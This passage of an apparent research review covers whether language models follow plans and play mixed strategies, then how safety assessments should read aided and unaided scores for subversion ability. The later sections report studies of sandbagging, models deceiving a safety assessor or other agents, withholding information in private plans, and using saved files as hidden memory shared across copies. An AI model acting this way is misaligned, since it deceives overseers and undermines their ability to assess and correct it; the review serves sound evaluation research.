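| Tasks on recorded websites (Mind2Web) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| Tasks on working websites (WebArena) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Models followed longer plans less often. On the household tasks, Gemma-4-26B followed 50 percent of its plans with four or five steps, but only 5 percent of those with six or seven. If it had been equally likely to keep to the plan at each step, it would have followed about 36 percent of the longer plans. The longer plans may also have been for harder tasks, which could explain part of the difference.

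The checking program gives only rough results. On 100 household runs, its agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges agreed with each other at only 0.35. People evidently struggle to tell whether a run followed its plan, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the general pattern.

Oota and colleagues also used control programs that directed the model through its plan. One held the model to a fixed plan, and another let it revise the remaining steps after each result. A third divided the task into subtasks, and a fourth tried several plans and selected the most promising attempt. The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were:

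| Tasks completed | Household tasks | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No declared plan | 44.0% | 38.4% |
| Plan in the prompt only | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 55.6% | 37.2% |
| Plan revised after each step | 63.3% | 39.5% |
| Task divided into subtasks | 84.0% | 44.2% |
| Several plans tried | 91.8% | 40.0% |

Putting the plan in the prompt made little difference. Enforcing a fixed plan added 7.6 points on the household tasks and 1.2 on the software repairs. The larger gains came from programs that also revised the plan, which involves further planning, or tried several plans, which gives the model extra attempts. Oota and colleagues attribute the largest gains to plan execution, but only the fixed-plan comparison comes close to isolating its effect.

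The model also had trouble choosing among these approaches. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose an approach for each household task, it completed 72.1 percent of the tasks, compared with 91.8 percent when the program always tried several plans. Choosing an approach is part of strategy, so these results are evidence of both limits.

A model that departs from a plan isn't always making a mistake, since it may have learned something that makes the plan obsolete. On the household tasks, plans that another model rated highly were also hardly more likely to succeed than the rest. An evaluator who supplies a strategy should therefore record both whether the model followed it and whether the model succeeded. If the model abandons the strategy and fails, its score is weak evidence of how well it could have carried the strategy out.

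## Can a model carry out a strategy that depends on chance?

Recent models are poor at choosing at random, even when the prompt tells them which probabilities to use. A tool that returns random numbers almost entirely solves this problem. But when models have to choose the probabilities themselves, some don't use the tool and remain predictable.

### Why the best play is often random

In the card game from the first section, a bettor who always bluffs or never bluffs can only break even against an observant opponent. Many games work this way when one player gains by predicting the other. The opponent can learn a fixed pattern and prepare for the next choice, but if the choices are random, the opponent can learn only how likely each one is. The player does best with probabilities that the opponent can't profit from knowing.

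Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested models on a game called asymmetric matching pennies. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right at the same time. The prizes depend on a base prize *u* and a multiplier *k*:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row gets *ku*, Column gets *u* | Row gets *u*, Column gets 2*u* |
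| Row plays Bottom | Row gets *u*, Column gets 2*u* | Row gets 2*u*, Column gets *u* |

When *k* is 2 or more, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If Row always plays Top, Column does best with Right. Row then does better with Bottom, Column responds with Left, and Row returns to Top. In equilibrium, both players must therefore choose at random. A player will do this only if both actions earn the same on average, because otherwise the player would always take the better one. So each player's probabilities must make the other player indifferent between their two actions.

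Suppose Row plays Top with probability *p*. Column's average earnings are:

- from Left: *p* × *u* + (1 − *p*) × 2*u* = (2 − *p*)*u*
- from Right: *p* × 2*u* + (1 − *p*) × *u* = (1 + *p*)*u*

These are equal when *p* = ½. Now suppose Column plays Left with probability *q*. Row's average earnings are:

- from Top: *q* × *ku* + (1 − *q*) × *u* = (1 + (*k* − 1)*q*)*u*
- from Bottom: *q* × *u* + (1 − *q*) × 2*u* = (2 − *q*)*u*

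These are equal when *kq* = 1, so *q* = 1/*k*. Row should play Top half the time whatever *k* is, and Column should play Left with probability 1/*k*.

With *k* = 8 and a base prize of $10, Row gets $80 if the players choose Top and Left. Column should play Left one time in eight, which gives Row the same average from both actions:

- from Top: ⅛ × $80 + ⅞ × $10 = $18.75
- from Bottom: ⅛ × $10 + ⅞ × $20 = $18.75

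If Row plays Top half the time, Column likewise averages $15 from either action. Row shouldn't play Top more often to pursue the $80, because an opponent who noticed could take advantage. If Row always played Top, for example, that opponent would always play Right, and Row would earn only $10 per game while Column earned $20.

Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy, both actions have the same expected payoff, so neither is a mistake. Predictability hurts a player only if the opponent can anticipate the choice, for example after observing many copies of the same model.

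### Models that state the right mix but don't play it

An early study, *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (Silva, 2024), found that a model could give the right probabilities without following them. The study used ordinary matching pennies, in which each player's equilibrium strategy is to choose Heads half the time. Mistral v0.3, a small open model, identified this strategy correctly but chose Heads in 77.9 percent of 1,000 runs. When the prompt told it to play the equilibrium, it chose Heads in 81.6 percent.

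Silva then asked the model to make its choice in Python code. It wrote a program that picked Heads or Tails with equal chances, which is right for the ordinary game. Code could make the choice random, but the model still had to find the right probabilities. In a modified game with a larger prize for the opponent, it should have chosen Heads one time in five, but it again wrote a program with equal chances.

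Newer, much stronger models also failed to follow stated probabilities. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and called Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 separate times for each probability. Models answered "0" almost every time when asked for "1" 49 percent of the time, but answered "1" almost every time once the requested probability passed 50 percent.

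Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, even at the maximum setting. The model also strongly preferred some words to others, but the stated probabilities overrode these preferences. It chose "sun" over "moon" about 98 percent of the time when both were meant to be equally likely, but never chose "sun" when the prompt set its probability at 49 percent.

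In another test, models had to assign a genetic fragment to one of two genes that it matched equally well. Earlier fragments had matched gene A 1,000 times and gene B 1,500 times, and the prompt asked for results that reflected these proportions. The right strategy is to choose A with 40 percent probability. All five models worked this out, but they chose A close to 0 percent of the time.

When Yang and Zhang presented a similar problem as a business decision, models were less likely to consider a mixed strategy. The prompt described a startup choosing between a luxury and an affordable product while a larger rival tried to match its choice. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the startup would want the affordable product's higher payoff, that the rival would expect this, and that the startup should therefore choose luxury. A rival who could follow the same reasoning would also choose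 luxury. The prompt's framing seems to have affected which strategy the models chose as well as how they carried it out.

### Testing the choice of strategy

Foster tested strategy and execution in separate tasks. In the matching pennies game, models had to choose their own strategy. In a second task with no opponent, the prompt stated the probabilities and models only had to follow them.

The subjects were three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Larger models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were not tested and may perform differently.

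Models often favour a particular letter or whichever option comes first. To separate these biases from strategy, Foster labelled the actions with letters and wrote 12 variants of every prompt. The variants covered every combination of three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning the letters to the actions, and both orders of listing the actions.

Each open model gave 40 valid replies to every variant, and each commercial model gave 10. Every reply came from a new conversation, so the models had no memory of earlier replies. The game used three base prizes, from $10 to $1,000. Combining the three prizes gives 1,440 replies per open model and 360 per commercial model for each role and value of *k*. In the second task, each open model gave 480 replies for each of nine probabilities, and each commercial model gave 120.

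In the game, the prompt described a one-time choice against "another participant" and listed both players' earnings. It did not tell models to choose at random or to maximise their earnings. With written reasoning, they played as follows:

| Share of replies | Row plays Top, *k* = 4 | Row plays Top, *k* = 8 | Column plays Left, *k* = 4 | Column plays Left, *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
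| Gemma 4 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 97.2% | 96.9% | 47.4% | 46.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6% | 95.0% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8% | 97.5% | 33.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At *k* = 8, each of the six models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of its replies as Row, although the correct rate is 50 percent. When the economists Goeree and Holt had people play a game with the same proportions, 96 percent also chose Top.

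A model can have the correct share without choosing at random. At *k* = 2, where Row and Column should each choose both actions equally often, every model's share as Row was close to 50 percent because the models almost always picked the first action listed, and each action came first in half of the prompts. Gemma 4 did this in all 1,440 of its replies. An opponent who saw the prompt could have predicted nearly every choice.

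The models' reasoning often included the correct equilibrium. Foster read 68 randomly selected replies from the games with *k* = 4 and *k* = 8. In all 16 replies from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8, the model calculated the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. In other replies, the model chose the action with the higher equilibrium probability, as if the most likely action were also the best one.

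Many of these models could therefore derive the correct strategy but didn't adopt it. As in the horse-racing game described earlier, that can be sensible against a predictable opponent. Gemini 3.8 Flash always played Right, which is the best response to a Row player who nearly always plays Top. With *k* = 8 and a $10 base prize, always playing Right would earn $19.60 per game against people who choose Top 96 percent of the time, compared with $15 in equilibrium.

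Gemini's play as Row is harder to defend. It chose Top 98.9 percent of the time, which would earn $10 per game against its own strategy as Column, while Bottom would earn $20. As Row, it predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile, but as Column it predicted that Row would pursue the large prize, so it chose Right. Foster points out that these predictions are inconsistent.

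### Testing execution with the probabilities supplied

In the second task, the prompt named two letters and stated the probability of each, from 1 to 99 percent. Foster measured the mean error, the average gap between a letter's stated probability and the share of replies that chose it.

Written reasoning made choices more deterministic. When the two probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the more likely letter after reasoning. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840.

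Qwen3.8's mean error rose from 9.1 percentage points without reasoning to 18.4 with it, but Gemma 4's changed little, from 18.2 to 17.6, and Nemotron's fell from 29.8 to 18.7. Without reasoning, Nemotron favoured whichever letter the prompt named first in its instruction about probabilities, and chose it in 56 percent of replies even when that letter's stated probability was 1 percent. With reasoning, Nemotron no longer made this mistake but made a different one.

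A player who always chose the more likely letter would have a mean error of 15.4 points even if its choices were perfectly balanced at 50 percent:

2 × (1 + 10 + 25 + 33.3) ÷ 9 ≈ 15.4

With reasoning, the six models had errors of 15.5 to 18.7 points. Nearly all of this error comes from choosing the more likely letter every time, and most of the rest from favouring one letter when both should have been equally likely.

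A higher temperature helped only in some cases. When Qwen3.8 answered without reasoning, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1 reduced its error from 17.6 to 9.1 points, but raising it further to 1.25 did not help. Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter at any temperature where its replies were still reliably valid. In the game, higher temperatures moved the frequency of choices towards one half, even when the correct probability was much lower.

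### What models do when they can see their past choices

In another version of the second task, Foster gave models a record of their earlier choices and had them make ten decisions in a row. The overall frequencies often improved, but the choices followed patterns.

When both letters should have been equally likely, the record led five of the six models to choose the named letter 49 to 55 percent of the time. They did this by switching letters between consecutive decisions 80 to 99 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for independent random choices. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences and 46 of Qwen3.8's contained exactly five of each letter, whereas fair coin flips would produce that split in only about 12 of 48 sequences.

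The other model, Nemotron, often repeated its previous choice, switching in only 41 percent of consecutive decisions. It chose the named letter 65 percent of the time.

Alternating doesn't work for unequal probabilities, and the three commercial models and Nemotron still nearly always chose the more likely letter. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 instead matched the number of times they chose each letter to its probability. When the named letter should have had a probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41. Independent choices would produce that count in about 12 of the 48.

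Yang and Zhang saw similar behaviour when they asked for several choices in a single reply. The first choice was still nearly always the more likely option, and later choices compensated for it. When each of ten choices should have had a 15 percent chance of being "1", models usually gave exactly one "1". Independent choices would give exactly one only about 35 percent of the time.

Patterns like these can hurt a player whose opponent sees the choices in order. If the player always uses each of two options five times in ten rounds, anyone who has watched nine rounds knows what the tenth will be. If the opponent sees only the totals, the same pattern may do no harm.

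Models can also follow such patterns in an actual game. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four open models play 50 rounds of matching pennies with a record of earlier rounds. When the models answered without reasoning, the three larger ones chose each option about half the time, mostly by alternating. In some test runs, one player won every round because the other kept repeating the same losing pattern, even though both players chose each option exactly half the time.

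None of the four models came close to equilibrium play in 12 randomly generated games where the only equilibrium was mixed. An evaluator who measured only how often a model took each action in matching pennies would have missed this failure.

### Why models struggle to choose at random

Language models have a source of chance. For each new token, the model calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A model that should answer "A" 70 percent of the time could do so by giving "A" a probability of 0.7. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) examined these probabilities in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and found them far too extreme.

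When asked for "A" 70 percent of the time and "B" 30 percent, GPT-4o answered "A" in all 200 calls. Its internal scores for the two answers differed by 14.75, which made "A" about 2.5 million times as likely as "B". A 70/30 split requires a difference of ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.85. Temperature divides the difference between the scores, so producing that split would take a temperature of about 14.75 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 17, but the highest setting available was 2.

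GPT-4o came close to the target distribution when Jang and colleagues asked it for 20 sample answers at once or for the probabilities themselves. It failed only when it had to give one random answer per call.

GPT-4o could not get around this by writing down a random number in its reasoning and applying a rule to it, because its numbers were not random enough. For the 70/30 split, one such rule is to answer "A" if the number is below 0.7 and "B" otherwise. In 200 attempts, the numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so the rule gave "A" every time. When the model had to pick a whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78 percent of calls.

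Newer models may have the same difficulty. In Foster's second task, about 65 percent of Gemma 4's replies described the outcome of an imagined draw, but the model never chose the less likely letter. Nemotron's reasoning often stated that it couldn't produce a random outcome.

Training models to follow instructions is part of the cause. Jang and colleagues compared three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after this training. They measured total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the requested and actual probabilities. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two distributions have no answers in common. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5.

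Additional training alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause the problem. A version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further training on code, but none on following instructions, had a distance of 0.17. Errors were generally smaller when the researchers applied only part of the change that instruction training had made to a model's parameters, and they grew when the researchers exaggerated it.

Yang and Zhang suspected reinforcement learning on problems with one correct answer, which could teach models to give the single best answer every time. The evidence gives this only limited support. OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training, had these distances:

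| Stage of training | Distance from the requested probabilities |
|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 0.236 |
| After imitating example answers | 0.321 |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers accounts for only 0.031 of the 0.206 total increase, but it came last and might have had a larger effect if it had come first. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones. All three families made sizeable errors on harder distributions even before instruction training, so although this training makes the problem worse, it is unlikely to be the only cause.

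Lekeas and Stamatopoulos studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Larger models always cooperated when they answered without reasoning, although the equilibrium is to defect. In Llama-3-8B, the researchers found an internal direction that they could adjust to make the model cooperate or defect. This mechanism doesn't explain the problem with carrying out strategies that depend on chance.

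The equilibrium in that game is a fixed choice, so the game doesn't test randomness. The tendency to cooperate also largely disappeared when the options were renamed from "Cooperate" and "Defect" to "Circle" and "Square". Adjusting the same direction had no reliable effect in matching pennies.

### What a random-number tool repairs

If a model can describe the right probabilities but can't produce random choices, an outside source of randomness should help. Foster gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. They could use it up to four times per decision and could ignore the result. To choose J with a probability of one third, a model could request a number and choose J if it was below 0.333.

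In the task with stated probabilities, all six models used the tool in at least 99 percent of decisions and nearly always applied a correct rule.

| Mean error with stated probabilities | No tool | Tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 18.7 points | 1.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 points | 2.1 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 points | 2.7 points |
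| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 points | 3.0 points |

The commercial models' larger remaining errors aren't evidence that they used the tool less well, because these models gave fewer replies. Chance alone would produce an average error of about 2.5 points in their samples and 1.3 points in the open models'. In this task, models had the strategy and lacked only a way to carry it out, which the tool provided.

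The tool helped less in the matching pennies game, because the models also had to choose a strategy. In the table below, the mean error is the average gap from the equilibrium probabilities across both roles and all three values of *k*. The last column shows how much more an opponent earns by exploiting the model's habits, as a percentage of equilibrium earnings.

| Model | Decisions using the tool, *k* = 4 and 8 | Mean error, no tool | Mean error, tool available | Opponent's gain, tool available |
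|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 7% | 18.5 points | 19.1 points | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 22.2 points | 8.5 points | 3.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 94% | 25.2 points | 5.4 points | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 17.3 points | 2.2 points | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 19.5 points | 4.8 points | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 17.1 points | 12.0 points | 6.6% |

Gemma 4 used the tool in 98 percent of decisions at *k* = 2, where the two actions looked equally good. When the prize for Top was larger, it usually picked an action without the tool, so having the tool made almost no difference to its play. Gemini 3.8 Flash used the tool in every decision at *k* = 2 but in only 38 percent at *k* = 8.

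Nemotron had a different problem. It used the tool in 94 percent of decisions at *k* = 4 and *k* = 8, but as Column it still played Left 33.0 percent of the time at *k* = 4 and 30.6 percent at *k* = 8, when the correct rates were 25 and 12.5 percent. It followed stated probabilities almost perfectly, so it was probably using the tool with the wrong probabilities. Both Gemma 4 and Nemotron were therefore still limited by their choice of strategy.

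This comparison is close to the two-by-two design described earlier, except that Foster didn't test the game with the equilibrium probabilities in the prompt. The horse-racing study in the previous section supplied both a strategy hint and random choices, and its weaker models still played predictably. So a model that plays accurately in a task without an opponent won't necessarily follow the same probabilities in a game.

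To estimate the opponent's gain, Foster chose the best response to one half of a model's replies and tested it on the other half. Without the tool, opponents gained between 16 and 56 percent. With it, they still gained about 4 to 14 percent against four of the six models. The gains against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, could be due to chance. The estimated gain against Luna is almost identical to the gain against Qwen3.8 but less certain because Luna gave fewer replies, so these results don't show that Luna was harder to exploit than Qwen3.8.

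A model's distance from equilibrium is also a poor guide to how much an opponent can gain. Nemotron's mean error with the tool was less than half of Gemini's, but it gave opponents about twice the gain. The reason is the large prize for Top and Left. With *k* = 8 and a base prize of $10, an opponent who always plays Top against Nemotron's 30.6 percent of Left earns, on average:

0.306 × $80 + 0.694 × $10 ≈ $31.40

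That is about two thirds more than the equilibrium earnings of $18.75. Gemini, by contrast, almost always played Right as Column. An opponent who knew this could play Bottom every time but would earn only about $20.

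## What may a safety assessment conclude from aided and unaided scores?

A model may score low without help and high with it. An assessor could treat the low score as evidence that the model could not succeed at subversion in deployment, when people use it for real work. Another assessor might rely only on the score with the most help, because the model may have that help in deployment. The right choice depends on how closely the test matches the deployment and how hard the model tried.

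### When a low unaided score is reassuring

The argument for the first reading is that the unaided condition is often realistic. People who deploy a model don't normally give it a plan for working against its overseers. If the overseers can read everything the model writes and each run starts with no memory of earlier ones, the model has to work out its plan in text they can read and choose the same plan as copies it can't communicate with. A test can be easier than deployment, since the evaluator tells the model what to aim for. A model that fails the unaided test would probably fail in deployment too.

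For this to hold, the model must have tried its best, and deployment must not give it more help than the test did. The evaluator must also have run enough attempts. If a model fails all of *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 100 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be about 3 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in another 100 attempts is 95 percent. A hundred failures therefore can't support a safety claim about a model that will run thousands of times. However, overseers who notice a failed attempt in deployment can withdraw the model before it succeeds.

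### When only the most aided score is safe to use

A model can get each kind of help in deployment. Files it saves between sessions can serve as private memory if no person reads them, and as shared notes if several copies of the model can read them. Models can also do a little planning without writing anything down, and the tasks they can complete without a chain of thought are getting longer. A model can learn a strategy in training, either from text that describes it or by practising similar tasks, so the next version may start with a strategy that the tested version could not find.

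Another reason to favour this reading is that unnecessary safeguards waste money and slow people down, but missing safeguards could allow serious harm. Bengio and colleagues describe company policies under which a developer must add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability. In 2025, several developers added them as a precaution, in some cases because they couldn't rule out that further testing would show a model had reached that level. These policies typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, so it is hard to say how much doubt should trigger a precaution.

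An evaluator who relies on the most aided score must give the model at least as much help as it might have in deployment. The help must also suit the model, since even a correct hint can lower a score. But the aids should be limited to those that deployment could plausibly provide, because an evaluator who dictates every move measures only whether the model can copy.

| Unaided score | Score with the most help | Reasonable conclusion |
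|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model probably lacks the ability, if it tried and could use the help |
| Low | High | The answer depends on whether deployment supplies the help |
| High | High | The model has the ability without help |
| High | Low | The help got in the way, so the unaided score is the better guide |

The second row is the difficult one. In the invented example from the second section, the model scored 0.25 with a private scratchpad and 0.40 with both the scratchpad and the strategy. Suppose that it will have a scratchpad in deployment, that the safeguards are adequate for scores up to 0.30, and that the assessors see a one in five chance that the model has learned the strategy. Its expected score is

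0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.28

The average score is under the limit, but the model's actual score would be either 0.25 or 0.40. Reporting only the average would hide the one in five chance that the safeguards are inadequate. Assessors should report both scores and explain why they think one is more likely.

### How a test can understate ability

The simplest cause is a poor test set-up. *Frontier Lag* illustrates how small losses combine when a test omits written reasoning, tools, careful prompts and other help. If a test omits nine such aids and each omission leaves 95 percent of a model's performance, the model retains 0.95⁹, or about 63 percent. If each omission leaves 90 percent, the model retains 39 percent. The calculation assumes that the losses are independent, but they are not, because one kind of help can often make up for the lack of another.

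Answer format also affects scores, and evaluators can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment because the effect differs between tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same tests. Multiple choice raised scores by 9 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but lowered them by 20 points on a test of whether models resist telling users what they want to hear.

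A model can also score low because it refuses or deliberately underperforms. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is harder to detect than refusal. Developers can train a model to sandbag so that they can study it, or the behaviour can emerge from what the model has learned (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, 2026).

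In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well evaluators can detect models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The password had to raise the score on at least one task by at least 10 percentage points. Because it gave no information about how to solve the tasks, a gain of that size showed that the model already had the ability.

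A second team then had to identify the two sandbaggers. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It wrongly flagged all three ordinary models and missed one sandbagger. When the team could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored both sandbaggers to full performance. It sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an increase didn't show that a model had been sandbagging. That uncertainty matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, because the first score was too low whether or not the model was sandbagging.

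This method has two limits in subversion tests. First, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, models that need a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform for their own reasons. Second, the demonstration worked only when it came from the task on which the model was sandbagging. In a subversion test, a correct demonstration would also show the model a strategy, so the evaluator should count the resulting score as a supplied-strategy score, even if the demonstration was meant only to get the model to try.

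A method that changes the model's internals could avoid this problem. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability* reports that switching off certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions in the text, recovered more of the hidden ability and barely reduced performance under honest conditions. The researchers chose the heads whose connections changed most during sandbagging. This method reveals no strategy to the model, but outside evaluators often lack the access it requires.

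### How a test can overstate ability

A supplied strategy may be one that the model would never have found. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a plan in any run and an 80 percent chance of carrying it out, its chance of success per run is

0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008

The supplied-strategy score of 80 percent then overstates the chance of success in a single unaided run by a factor of a thousand. But over 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one success is about 55 percent. If copies share notes, the fact that discoveries are rare offers even less protection.

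A scratchpad can also be unrealistic. If the developer reads the model's reasoning in deployment, a test in which nobody acts on what the model writes will overstate what it could do there. The realism of other test conditions matters too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that benchmarks may leave out the tools, users, permissions and incentives that determine what a system does elsewhere. This can make a model look more useful in practice than it is, or hide relevant behaviour.

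A weak opponent can also inflate a score. In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, Pham (2025) tested four models' ability to deceive another model, with and without instructions to do so. In the first game, the tested model played Maya, a blogger who earns a 20 percent commission when tourists choose a restaurant called Coco. The other model played Alex, a tourist who wants authentic food, which a different restaurant serves better. The deception succeeded if Alex chose Coco.

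The uninstructed version asked Maya to balance her business needs with her reputation. The instructed version told her to put commissions first, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then succeeded almost every time. Without the instruction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet deceived Alex in 85 percent of trials in one setting, where Alex fully trusted Maya and both could see their past consultations. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 chose to deceive in at most half of trials in some settings, but 95 to 100 percent of their attempts succeeded.

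The attempt rate and the success rate among attempts separate inclination from ability. A model that tries to deceive in half of its runs and succeeds in 95 percent of those has an overall success rate of about 48 percent. The 95 percent may also differ from the model's success rate when it is instructed to deceive, because a model that chooses when to deceive may do so only when success looks easy.

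Besides making the models try, Pham's instructions told Maya to be subtle, steer clients towards Coco and mislead those who hesitated, which amounts to a strategy hint. Any difference between the versions could therefore come from the hint, greater effort or both. The models wrote private reasoning in both versions, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a scratchpad.

In the second game, one model was told that it was misaligned and faced a safety assessment by another model. All four models tried to deceive the assessor in every round, even when they could confess, and three of them always succeeded. With scores this high in both versions, the game can't show whether instructions improved the models' ability. Some results also rest on only 20 rounds, and 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 86 percent. The assessor was either Llama 3.3 or GPT-4o,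 and a stronger one might have been much harder to deceive.

### When the scratchpad changes behaviour or its measurement

A scratchpad can help a model succeed, but it can also reveal behaviour that evaluators would otherwise miss. In that case, a higher measured rate of deception doesn't mean the model has become more deceptive.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues observed this in a simulated settlement in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Four copies of GPT-5.4 gathered resources and could keep the settlement alive by contributing food and water. In each of ten rounds, every copy wrote a plan that only the experimenters could read, had the option to send messages, then chose an action. The prompts never mentioned deception. Shi (2026) gives a fuller account in *The Structure of Deception*.

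In the aligned games, every copy's goal was to ensure the settlement survived. In the competitive games, each copy's goal was to end with the most resources, and the mixed games combined different goals. There were 50 games of each kind, giving 6,000 observations, each of one copy in one round.

| | Aligned | Mixed | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive messages, as a share of those the experimenters could check | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
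| Messages per copy per round | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Observations with planned deception | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
| Observations with unplanned deception | 20.10% | 12.20% | 6.15% |
| Planned deception that involved no deceptive message | 61.1% | 85.2% | 92.9% |

Counting both planned and unplanned deception, the competitive copies deceived in 30.80 percent of observations and the aligned copies in 24.85 percent, even though the aligned copies were the most deceptive judged by their messages alone. The competitive copies mostly planned to withhold information, then stayed silent or sent reports that were true but incomplete. This withholding accounts for about 23 percent of all their observations (0.929 × 24.65). Without access to the private plans, the experimenters could not have distinguished it from having nothing to report.

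The definition of deception may overstate how deceptive the aligned copies were. A message counted as fabrication if its sender had not observed what it described, even if the information was true and came from another copy. Copies that shared more information therefore had more chances to be counted as fabricating. The figures for planned deception depend on a language model's judgement of each plan, and a written plan may not reflect what determined the choice. Shi tested only one model, at low reasoning effort, so the results may not hold for other models.

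It is less clear whether a private plan makes models deceive more. *When Agents Lie* describes repeated games in which models wrote a private plan, announced an action and then acted. In the games with the most deception, when models broke an announcement, they had already planned to do so over 90 percent of the time. Shi's one-shot games had no planning stage, and when models broke promises, usually nothing they wrote showed that they were aware of it. Shi suggests that having to plan an announcement leads models to think about departing from it. But the repeated games also let models write their own announcements and learn from earlier rounds, so the planning stage may not explain the difference.

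The type of game had a large effect on the deception rate even when the procedure stayed the same. According to Shi, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent of its announcements in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but 15.3 percent in a game where the group depends on its weakest contributor. A deception rate from one game is therefore poor evidence of how a model would behave in another.

Evaluators can test whether a scratchpad changes behaviour by running the same game with and without it and comparing the models' actions instead of their plans. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) includes a test of this kind. GPT-4 played a stock trader who could act on an insider tip and then hide the reason from a manager, and the researchers removed the scratchpad as one of several changes to the setup. More recently,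 Foster found that written reasoning made Qwen3.8 follow stated probabilities less closely, though that task did not involve deception.

A measured rate of deception can also depend partly on a model's own account of its behaviour. *Do Language Models Deceive?* reports deception in 44 percent of competitive interactions in simulated art auctions, although the models were not instructed to deceive. The models classified their own tactics, so the measured rate would fall if a model stopped describing its deceptive tactics but continued to use them.

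### Why results age

Many evaluations test models that are already behind the leading ones. *Frontier Lag* measures this gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. In 12,668 papers, the median gap between the tested models and the best available model was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was 3.52 points in papers that gave their testing dates, so uncertain dates may account for some of the larger figure. Readers can't assume that findings about older models hold for newer ones, though the gap alone doesn't make those findings wrong.

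Comparisons with and without a scratchpad also become outdated because many current models reason before they answer by default. An older experiment may have compared a model that answered at once with one that wrote out its reasoning. If an evaluator repeats it by adding a scratchpad to a model that already reasons privately, both conditions include written reasoning. The scores may then be almost the same, and the evaluator could wrongly conclude that written reasoning doesn't matter.

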